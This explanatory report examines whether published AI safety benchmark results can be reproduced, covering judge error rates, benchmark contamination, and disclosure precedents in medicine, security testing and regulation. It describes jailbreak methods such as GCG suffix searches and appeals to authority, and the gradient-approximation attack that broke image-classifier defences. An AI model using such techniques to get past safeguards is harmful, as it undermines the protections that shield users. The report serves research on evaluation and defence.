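At the published error rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses, even for a model that never gives a harmful response. But across all eight models, it flagged only 11.1% of responses to plain requests and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks, so the published rates can't apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole.

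MLCommons calibrated the judge on a separate set of 859 human-labelled responses. These may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Most had only one label, so some labels could be wrong. Anyone with the benchmark's responses could label a fresh sample and measure the error rates again, but MLCommons shares the responses only with authorised reviewers. It cautions against treating the percentages as precise, but says the judge was stable enough to rank models against each other.

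MLCommons also disclosed a mistake of its own. One jailbreak used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight that MLCommons tested. This may have made the model look more vulnerable than it is. MLCommons calculates that leaving out that jailbreak would lower the model's rate of harmful responses, $R$, by at most $(1-R)/10$. The jailbreak accounts for about one in 11 of the responses. If it succeeded every time, the average for the other ten would be

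$$\frac{11R - 1}{10} = R - \frac{1-R}{10}$$

Readers can confirm this limit, but they can't work out the actual effect because MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results for each kind of jailbreak.

The new benchmark's headline number is the "resilience gap", which measures how much the rate of harmful responses rises when a jailbreak disguises the request. The gap averaged 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version. MLCommons warns against reading this as progress, because it changed the models, requests, jailbreaks and judge between versions. The three smallest models had a gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, but three models are too few to confirm it.

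### Available, runnable and reproduced

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of attacks on AI agents and looked more closely at 22 with released code, attack prompts, data or scoring scripts. They caution that releasing these materials lets others inspect the method but doesn't establish that the materials are complete, that the code runs or that anyone has reproduced the result.

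Baek and colleagues chose the 22 studies because they had released something, so the sample can't show how common release is. Nobody appears to have measured what share of safety benchmark repositories run as released. The closest figure is Qin and Tong's count of tests with enough surviving evidence to reconstruct past claims, but many of the tests without enough evidence had working code.

Counting the repositories that run would also miss the most serious problems. Every test in the benchmark that Shaw audited ran to the end, including the 39 whose attacks never arrived, so a reviewer who checked only that the code ran would have approved the benchmark.

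The companies that checked EVMbench had commercial reasons to do so. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing to announce AI security work. BlockSec is a security firm and benefits from the conclusion that AI can't yet replace human auditors. Their interests don't make the findings wrong, and anyone can examine the four disputed items because OpenAI and its partners released the tasks. But benchmarks that don't affect any company's sales may go unchecked for much longer.

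These cases can't show how often published safety results are wrong. A re-run that confirms a result attracts less attention than one that overturns it, so failures are probably over-represented among the re-runs that people hear about. Results whose authors released nothing are missing, since outsiders had nothing to re-run.

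## Whether releasing a test spoils it or helps attackers

Developers can defend keeping a safety test secret on the grounds that a public test may stop measuring safety once developers have prepared for it, and that it may give attackers material they can use. Each claim needs its own evidence. A list of rude questions could become useless as a test within months without helping any attacker, while instructions for making a nerve agent would stay dangerous long after everyone stopped testing with them.

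### How a public test loses value

Developers train models on text from the web, so a test posted online can end up in the training data by accident. Developers can also tune a model or filter to the test on purpose. If the test consists of fixed attacks, they can block those exact texts while reworded versions still get through.

Suppose a filter blocks 70 of 100 published attacks, and its vendor adds the 30 it missed to a blocklist. The score rises to 100%, but the filter is no better at catching reworded versions of those 30. If the vendor instead trains the filter on the 30 attacks, it may learn to catch similar ones, and its block rate on new attacks might rise from 70% to 80%. The public score of 100% would still overstate how well the filter handles new attacks, even though the training improved it.

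HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, claims that public attack collections quickly become unreliable tests because defenders train on them, which inflates detection rates. That is plausible, but HiddenLayer offers no measurements, and it gains customers if people distrust free tests.

### An attack that stopped working

The 2024 release of *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a small test of this claim. It included 100 harmful requests, the jailbreak prompts, the models' responses and the judge's verdicts. One of the jailbreaks was GCG, which adds a suffix to each request. The researchers found the suffixes by searching on the open-weight model Vicuna, then tried them on OpenAI's models, where they succeeded on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. When the researchers sent the same suffixes again on 5 June 2024, after the release, the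 success rate on the GPT models was about 5%. They thought safety patches were the likely cause of the drop.

GPT-4 started at 4%, so almost all of the drop was in GPT-3.5. The drop is too large to be chance with 100 requests. But Chao and colleagues had shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them, so OpenAI could have made the same patches even if the prompts had never become public.

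The attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 could have fallen from 47% to 5% because OpenAI made the model resistant to suffixes of this kind, because it blocked the published ones, or both. The new score would be accurate if the model had become resistant, but misleading if OpenAI had only blocked the published suffixes. A researcher could have checked by running the GCG search again and trying the new suffixes on GPT-3.5. A success rate near 5% would have pointed to a resistant model, and one near 47% to a spoiled test. Chao and colleagues do not report such a run.

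Anyone who tried to reproduce the 47% after June 2024 would have failed, even though the original figure was probably correct. Readers can still re-derive that figure from the published responses and verdicts. The results on Vicuna should stay reproducible for longer, because a company cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a public benchmark losing its usefulness is a capability test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers screen a larger set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

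OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each bug, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the bugs. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

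OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the website-building toolkit Django, a fix could pass only if it used the `edit_only` parameter, which the instructions did not clearly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Solving all 31 tasks adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the solutions, though, and OpenAI does not estimate how much contamination added to any model's score.

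A separate audit by OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never gave, and others checked for features that the instructions left out. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest possible score for a model that hadn't seen them would be about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

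This is strong evidence that a public benchmark can lose its value, but weaker evidence that releasing the benchmark was the cause. The bugs, the fixes and Django's release notes were already public, so models could have learned the fixes from the same websites even if OpenAI had kept its list of 500 bugs secret. The lesson applies most directly to tests built from public material, such as the smart contract flaws in EVMbench.

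OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because of the same kinds of mismatch between instructions and tests. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented these faults and would have stopped OpenAI's reviewers from finding them.

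Deliberate tuning is a bigger worry for safety tests than for coding tests, because a model can learn to refuse 500 listed requests much more easily than it can learn to fix 500 bugs. Accidental exposure during training is perhaps a smaller worry, because a harmful request on a web page does not usually come with a refusal for the model to copy. Raw text from JailbreakBench, which includes harmful answers, might even teach a model to comply.

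### Gaps between public and new prompts

If developers have tuned their systems to public safety tests, those systems should do worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests contamination may be partly responsible.

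Harmless prompts complicate the comparison. By the paper's totals, there are 500 among the public prompts but only ten among the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through therefore scores well on the public prompts and badly on the new ones, even if it is equally poor at catching attacks in both. The first two columns of figures below are Young's. The last two show the share of harmful prompts each filter caught, calculated from the same totals. These shares are ranges because the paper does not report how each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts.

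| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's 26-point gap between public and new prompts nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are compared, because it missed almost four in five of them in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap remains above 50 points, so the mix of prompts explains very little of it.

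The gap still has several possible causes. Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination and that the gap could reflect a change in the style of the prompts. Most of the public prompts are requests for something openly harmful, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Young wrote many of the new ones to sound like ordinary professional requests. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A real vendor might ask the same thing, so a filter that lets it through has not clearly failed.

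*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) suggests how much a filter's score can depend on whether it trained on other prompts from the same dataset, even if it never saw the test prompts themselves. The paper describes classifiers that detect attacks from a language model's internal activity, trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Researchers usually train on part of each dataset and test on the rest. A stricter procedure is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on that. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher under the usual procedure than under the stricter one.

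The classifiers had learned partly from clues about a prompt's source. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time, and if a dataset contains mostly attacks, a classifier can often label its prompts correctly by recognising their style. Tuning a filter to a public corpus can therefore raise its score on other prompts by the same writers, including unreleased ones.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compared old and new prompts on models rather than filters. Naphade rewrote AIR-BENCH 2024, a public set of harmful requests covering risks named in laws and company policies, and added 21 categories. The same judge scored 14 models on both versions, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. On English prompts, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new version. The average fall was 0.07 without the two models whose providers blocked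 every prompt in both versions before it reached the model.

The new prompts are also meant to be harder, so the fall in scores does not measure spoiling. Half of them, for example, begin with an appeal to authority. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, a few months before the original benchmark came out, so the model could hardly have been trained on the published prompts. Its score still fell by 0.09, more than the average. Harder prompts alone can therefore produce a gap of this size. Kimi K2's score fell much further, from 0.81 to 0.62, which took it from fourth place to ninth. It may have learned the old prompts, or it may just be more susceptible to claims of authority.

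A cleaner experiment would have the same people write one large set of prompts, release a random half, and test new models on both halves a year later. MLCommons has the materials for this in AILuminate's practice and official sets, but Ghosh and colleagues describe how MLCommons would check for overfitting and don't report a measured gap between the two sets.

### What an attacker could use

The danger of releasing a test depends on which parts the developer releases. A harmful request by itself is usually of little use to an attacker, because anyone who wants a phishing email can think of asking for one. Expert-written requests are an exception, since a detailed question about a weapon can reveal which step is difficult or which approach is worth trying.

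A working jailbreak is more useful to an attacker, at least for a while, because it can be pasted in without understanding why it works. Companies can patch the models they host, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-3.5. But one attack in the JailbreakBench collection succeeded on 90% of requests to the open-weight Llama 2, and it should still work on any downloaded copy that runs without extra protection.

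The models' answers can be the most dangerous part of a test to release. If an answer gives correct and complete instructions for making a weapon, readers can follow them without jailbreaking a model, and patching the model won't remove the published information. Refusals reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, so a developer can publish them and remove the harmful details from the other answers.

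Harness code that sends prompts and counts verdicts poses little risk. Code that searches for new jailbreaks poses more, since an attacker can use it to produce new attacks after a company has patched the old ones. Developers sometimes keep both in one repository, but they can release the harness without the search code.

Chao and colleagues give three reasons for releasing everything. The code for most jailbreaks was already public, most of the information requested in their benchmark was available through search engines, and developers could make models safer by training them on the published jailbreaks. Within two months, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, had put parts of the benchmark to legitimate use in their own work.

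Their argument is convincing for 100 fairly ordinary requests and the models of 2024. It is weaker for a model that can correct a user's mistakes or combine scattered facts into a workable plan, because its answers could be more useful than the web pages it learned from. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks that are still private.

HiddenLayer is more cautious and withholds attacks it considers truly dangerous, to avoid helping attackers. But it also says that attackers of average skill already have many effective tools. If so, most attacks in a typical public test would add little to what they have.

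Neither HiddenLayer nor Chao and colleagues cite a case in which an attacker used a released test, so both positions rest on judgements about what attackers would do. Outsiders would have difficulty finding such cases, because an attacker who copies a prompt leaves a trace only in the provider's records. Providers could produce better evidence than either side has now by searching those records for the text of published jailbreaks and reporting how often it appeared outside research accounts.

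### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can reduce both risks without withholding everything, but most of the ways to do so make some checks harder.

A marker or "canary" string is a long, random sequence of characters that test creators can put in a test's files without hindering readers. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, it has probably trained on the test or on a page that quotes it, but failure to recite it proves little. The string doesn't help if someone reposts the prompts without it, and it doesn't stop deliberate tuning. It also would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the original bug reports and fixes had no marker. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for these strings and recommends putting published tests behind a password, which keeps out automated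 collectors while letting readers open the files.

Replacing the prompts regularly gives developers less time to tune their models to them. The software behind *AIR-BENCH Live* monitors 16 sources of laws and policies, proposes new categories of risk, and uses language models to write, criticise and translate the prompts. If the authors publish each set of prompts and its logs when they retire it, readers can re-derive the old scores. But readers can't compare scores over time unless the authors run the old and new prompts on the same models with the same judge, as Naphade did.

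Replacing tests often also leaves less time to find mistakes in them. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the later audit still found about 82 faulty ones. AIR-BENCH Live can run without any human review of its prompts.

A partly hidden test, such as AILuminate, lets outsiders inspect a sample of the prompts but not reproduce the official score. A gap between the public and hidden scores can reveal that a system was tuned to the public prompts. But if the same writers wrote both sets, a filter that has learned their style could do equally well on both, and comparing the scores would not reveal this. The solution is to add a smaller hidden set from different writers, while keeping the original hidden set to detect memorised prompts.

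Delayed release suits attacks that a company can patch, but not instructions for a weapon, which will be just as dangerous in a year. Chao and colleagues used a short delay, sharing their jailbreaks with AI companies before publication. Until the release, readers cannot re-derive the score, even though customers may be choosing a product during that time. The developer also needs to keep the logs, in case the model changes before the release. In the meantime, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, so that readers can later confirm that nobody altered them.

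The most dangerous tests may never be suitable for public release. For these, a developer can publish a table with one row per attempt, showing the type of attack, the judge's verdict and an anonymous label for the goal. Readers can use it to recalculate the headline number, try another counting rule, and see how many of the attacks share a goal. They cannot check whether a prompt is really an attack, whether the judge was right, or whether a stronger attack would succeed. Approved reviewers would have to make those checks in confidence, as in the controlled tier that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

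Publishing even a few counts can help when the test's details are withheld. Young withheld the detailed templates for the new prompts to prevent misuse, but the published totals were enough to explain most of Llama Guard's apparent drop, though not to determine how many of the new prompts a good filter should have blocked.

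## Precedents for disclosure rules, and what is required now

Young published those totals by choice, and a vendor with a disappointing result could have left them out. Supporters of disclosure rules want to remove that choice. Computer science, security testing and medicine have all tried such rules, and some have been in force long enough for researchers to measure what changed.

### Code at machine-learning conferences

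Machine-learning researchers have long had trouble reproducing each other's results, partly because papers left out code, settings or the number of runs. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a policy on sharing code, a checklist for authors, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce the results of accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the outcomes of these measures.

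The code policy was mild. It applied to accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and authors had until the final-version deadline to comply. The table compares it with the previous year's policy and with the policy of ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
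| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | not reported | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

A rise of more than 24 percentage points in a year is large, but code sharing was already becoming more common, and without a comparison group the policy's effect can't be separated from that trend. Company researchers had objected that their software was proprietary, but most papers with industry authors came with code by the final deadline.

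The checklist worked less well. When authors ticked the box for providing code at submission, reviewers confirmed it only 71.5% of the time. A later study of language-processing conferences, *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), found that 47.5% of accepted papers reported a link to code, and estimated that the true share might be 32.8%. In 89% of NeurIPS submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, but in 36% they answered that error bars did not apply, so at least a quarter of submissions included experiments but were marked as not needing error bars. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

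Reviewers used the code more than the organisers had expected. Reviewers reported code in 5,298 responses. They had looked at it in 2,255 of these, and found it useful in 1,315 of those. But Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved research quality.

The gains may not have lasted. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted code releases at NeurIPS, ICML and three other leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at two the decline had begun in 2023. They don't establish why. Papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average, so researchers had some reason to share it, although better papers may be more likely to come with code.

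Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences can make every paper fully reproducible, so they propose a check that takes less work. Authors would submit their experiment logs, their raw results and the code that turns those results into the reported figure, and a reviewer would recalculate it. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short script took about five minutes on average and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. An author could forge the results file, but the check would catch honest mistakes in calculating and copying numbers.

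This is the most useful part of the precedent for safety results, because a developer could supply a log of verdicts without releasing a model. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. A conference can reject a paper, so even its requests have some force, but its rules do not cover a developer's own announcements. The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues has the same limit.

### What an artefact badge certifies

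ACM rewards disclosure with badges. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes three main types. An "available" badge means that the authors have permanently archived their artefacts. An "evaluated" badge means that reviewers have examined whether the artefacts are documented, consistent, complete and runnable. Only a "results validated" badge means that a separate study has confirmed the findings.

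*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) reviewed research that applies language models to software engineering and found badges on only 63 papers, or 9.8%. The "available" badge was the most common. Papers with badges still showed warning signs of poor reproducibility, though some of the yearly samples were very small.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce studies from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. They began with 85 articles, including seven chosen because they had badges. Eighteen of the 85 used OpenAI's models and appeared to come with complete artefacts, but thirteen of those turned out to be unsuitable for a re-run. Of the five that ran, none reproduced fully, though two seemed partly reproducible.

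Many of the articles had no badge, so this tests released artefacts in general, not badges. ACM does not prescribe how conferences carry out the checks, so the same badge can mean a thorough inspection at one conference and a quick look at another.

ACM's badge system lets reviewers inspect proprietary artefacts that the public never sees, which would also be useful for safety results. But a hosted model, unlike an archived program, may change over time. A badge on a safety result would therefore have to name the model version and the date, and it would provide little evidence about the version that customers use later.

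### Defences for image classifiers

The requirement to test safeguards with adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In the 2010s researchers published many defences against this, most of which scored highly against existing attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). All came from that year's ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The standard attack calculates the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the classifier's output, and changes the pixels accordingly. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless. A defence can do this by rounding the pixel values before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel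 usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no information about how to change the pixel, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

To get around this, the researchers ran the rounding step $g$ as normal but ignored it when they calculated the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ is the current image. The approximation works because rounding an image barely changes it. When a defence changed the image randomly, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

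After this, researchers came to expect anyone proposing a defence to attack it with a method designed to beat it. Carlini and others published a guide to this kind of testing, with a checklist, in 2019. The expectation changed what people published, but less than its supporters had hoped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. The papers proposing these defences had included adaptive tests, but the attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

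Those 13 were not a random sample, but a broader check the same year had similar results. Croce and Hein ran a standard set of automated attacks on more than 50 published models, and all but one were less accurate under attack than their authors had reported.

The comparison with language models is close. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini also worked on, found researchers again relying mostly on fixed lists of known attacks. But an image attack has an agreed limit on how far the pixels may move and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has no such limit and somebody has to judge the answer. A rule requiring developers to report an adaptive attack would therefore leave even more room for a weak test than it did with images. The 2018 and 2020 critics could expose weak tests because many of the original authors had shared code or trained models for others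 to attack.

### Antivirus testing standards

Filters for language models most resemble antivirus software. For both, vendors advertise a detection rate, attackers adapt, and testers have good reason not to publish the samples. Early antivirus tests often scanned a stored collection of old malware. These scans gave no credit for recognising malware by its behaviour, and some collections contained damaged or harmless files.

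Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to improve testing. Under its principles, testers should check that their samples are malicious, measure false alarms as well as detection, and be reasonably open about their methods. In 2018, AMTSO adopted a formal protocol. Testers who follow it publish a plan before the test, notify the vendors whose products they will include, and let those vendors comment. AMTSO then announces whether the test complied, but it does not certify that the scores are correct.

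Several well-known laboratories use the protocol. No public study appears to have measured whether it made their scores more accurate, and outsiders usually can't reproduce a score because they don't have the samples. Tested vendors, however, can often examine the attacks they missed and dispute them. Vendors have the skill and the motive to find mistakes, but their disputes tend to raise scores. A vendor will challenge a harmless file that the tester counted as a missed attack, but has no reason to challenge one counted as a successful detection.

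The protocol also led to a lawsuit in 2018, when NSS Labs, a testing company, accused AMTSO and three vendors of conspiring to shut out testers who did not follow it. NSS dropped the case the next year, before a court decided whether the accusation was true. A similar body for AI filters will face the same suspicion if vendors make up most of its membership.

### MITRE publishes results and vendors add the percentages

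MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, tests security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018 and imitate the methods of known hacking groups. MITRE runs the attack in small steps against each product and publishes what the product detected at every step, with screenshots. It does not award scores, rank the products or name a winner. It has also released many of its attack plans so that others can run similar attacks.

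Vendors calculate their own headline numbers from this material. Suppose a test has 100 steps. A product records raw data about 98 of them and correctly identifies what the attacker was doing in 70. The vendor then changes the product's settings, as MITRE allows, and the product identifies 85 on a second attempt. The vendor can truthfully advertise "98% visibility" or "85% of attack techniques identified", although a customer who installs the product with its original settings should expect it to identify 70%.

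After the 2023 round, for example, Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection and 100% protection. MITRE did not measure false alarms in that round, so the detection figure meant little by itself. MITRE added harmless activity to the test in 2024.

Vendors still made headline claims after detailed results were published, but outsiders could check them. A rival, journalist or customer can download the results, count the steps and find out which definition of detection a vendor used. Of these precedents, this one comes closest to giving outsiders what they need to recalculate a safety number. The approach would also work well for AI filters, because a tester could publish the verdicts without the attacks.

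Taking part is voluntary, however, and vendors pay to do so. Thirty took part in 2022 but only 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not. They said they wanted to concentrate on their products, but a vendor that expects a poor result could give the same reason.

### Clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience with rules against selective reporting. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, researchers had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as though they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded.

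In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public register. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and had a few extra months to register trials already under way. Between May and October that year, the number of trials on the main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

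A 2007 US law went further and required many trials to post their results on the register, normally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had posted results on time, and 64% had posted them at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any. The editors had no legal powers, but they used their control over publication in their journals, which researchers badly wanted.

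Registration may also have changed trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can no longer measure ten outcomes and emphasise the best. Other changes could also explain part of the drop, such as improvements in ordinary heart treatment that left new drugs less room to do better.

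Some researchers registered the outcomes they planned to measure and then reported different ones. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their original plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal. The journals published 23 of these letters. People outside the research teams could find the discrepancies only because the plans had been registered.

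An AI developer could likewise register its corpus, setting, judge and counting rule before a safety test. That would prevent it from announcing the best of ten settings as if it had tested only one. But safety tests are easier to run in secret than clinical trials, which take years and involve hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. A developer can run a safety test overnight, discard the result, and register only the setting that did best. Registration would work much better if an outside tester supplied new prompts after the developer had registered its choices.

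### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, which it calls systemic risks. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the Code that accompanies the Act, sets out how they can do so. On a page hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, its chairs describe it as a tool for complying with the Act. The chapter covers models but not the systems built on them, so a company that only sells a filter has no duties under it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only this chapter.

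The Code contains the strongest language on reproducibility of any current instrument. Signatories commit to evaluations that others could repeat with consistent results, given the same data, code and conditions. They can support this, for example, by citing a successful reproduction by a third party or by securely giving their evaluation data and code to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

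They must also prepare a report on each model before release and send it to the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the developer ran and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it may need to, because if 5% of a model's responses are harmful, five random samples will contain no harmful response about 77% of the time.

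Signatories must generally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that already complies with the Code or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A researcher or customer could not re-derive a developer's number from the summary, though an official who asked for enough data might be able to.

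### Guidance on reporting from NIST and STREAM

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations would help outsiders more if developers followed all of it. The draft, which NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026, has sections on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and advises evaluators to qualify their claims.

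An outsider could recompute the headline number from the item-level results and check the judge against the transcripts. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and even a developer that follows it only has to consider reporting item-level results. The guidance mainly covers measuring capabilities, though NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask evaluators to report how much the result for each task varies between runs. They tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. If an agent always fails the same 30% of tasks, its developer can look for the cause, but if it fails a different 30% each time, it is hard to trust with any of them. In a safety test, reporting this variation would reveal the kind of disagreement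 that Alotaibi and Ahmed found between repeat runs.

In July 2026 NIST also released draft templates for the documents that companies publish about their AI systems, and accepted comments until mid-September. Templates can make omissions easier to see, since a skipped item leaves an empty box, but they would be no more binding than the guidance on benchmarks.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Developers describe what the test measures and why it matters for a real threat, how many questions it has, how it was scored, which version of the model took it, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's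 abilities. They also report the uncertainty in the results and how people performed on the same test.

These details would let a reader spot a weak test or an unfair comparison, and often estimate a margin of error. They would not let the reader recalculate the score, because STREAM does not require a result for each question. For tests about weapons, withholding the questions is a reasonable compromise, but withholding the results is less reasonable because a developer could publish them at little risk.

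### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that make the most capable models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the annual audits begin a year later, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, so no developer had yet had to commission one in late 2026.

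The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to run a certain benchmark before each release, the auditor can check whether it did. The law does not require the auditor to rerun the benchmark or judge whether it was a good one.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers may remove what they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A corpus could fall under any of these exceptions, and a company might argue that its harness is a trade secret.

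Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the law encourages but does not require them to match or exceed the industry's best practice in what they disclose. None of this would give an outsider enough information to reproduce a benchmark result. If a developer promised in its framework to publish its logs, the auditor could check whether it had done so, but the law does not require that promise.

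The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine may matter less than the embarrassment of a bad audit. The history of trial reporting suggests that the law's effect will depend on whether the attorney general acts against the first companies that ignore it.

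### The White House accord

The most recent commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also the least specific. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing".

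In the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator separately assess the same controls. A committee of the company's board receives the reports. The quoted commitments do not require anyone to publish these reports or any test result.

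The accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promises and announce figures that nobody could compare or re-derive. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could still adopt a shared disclosure rule, such as publishing the counts behind every percentage.
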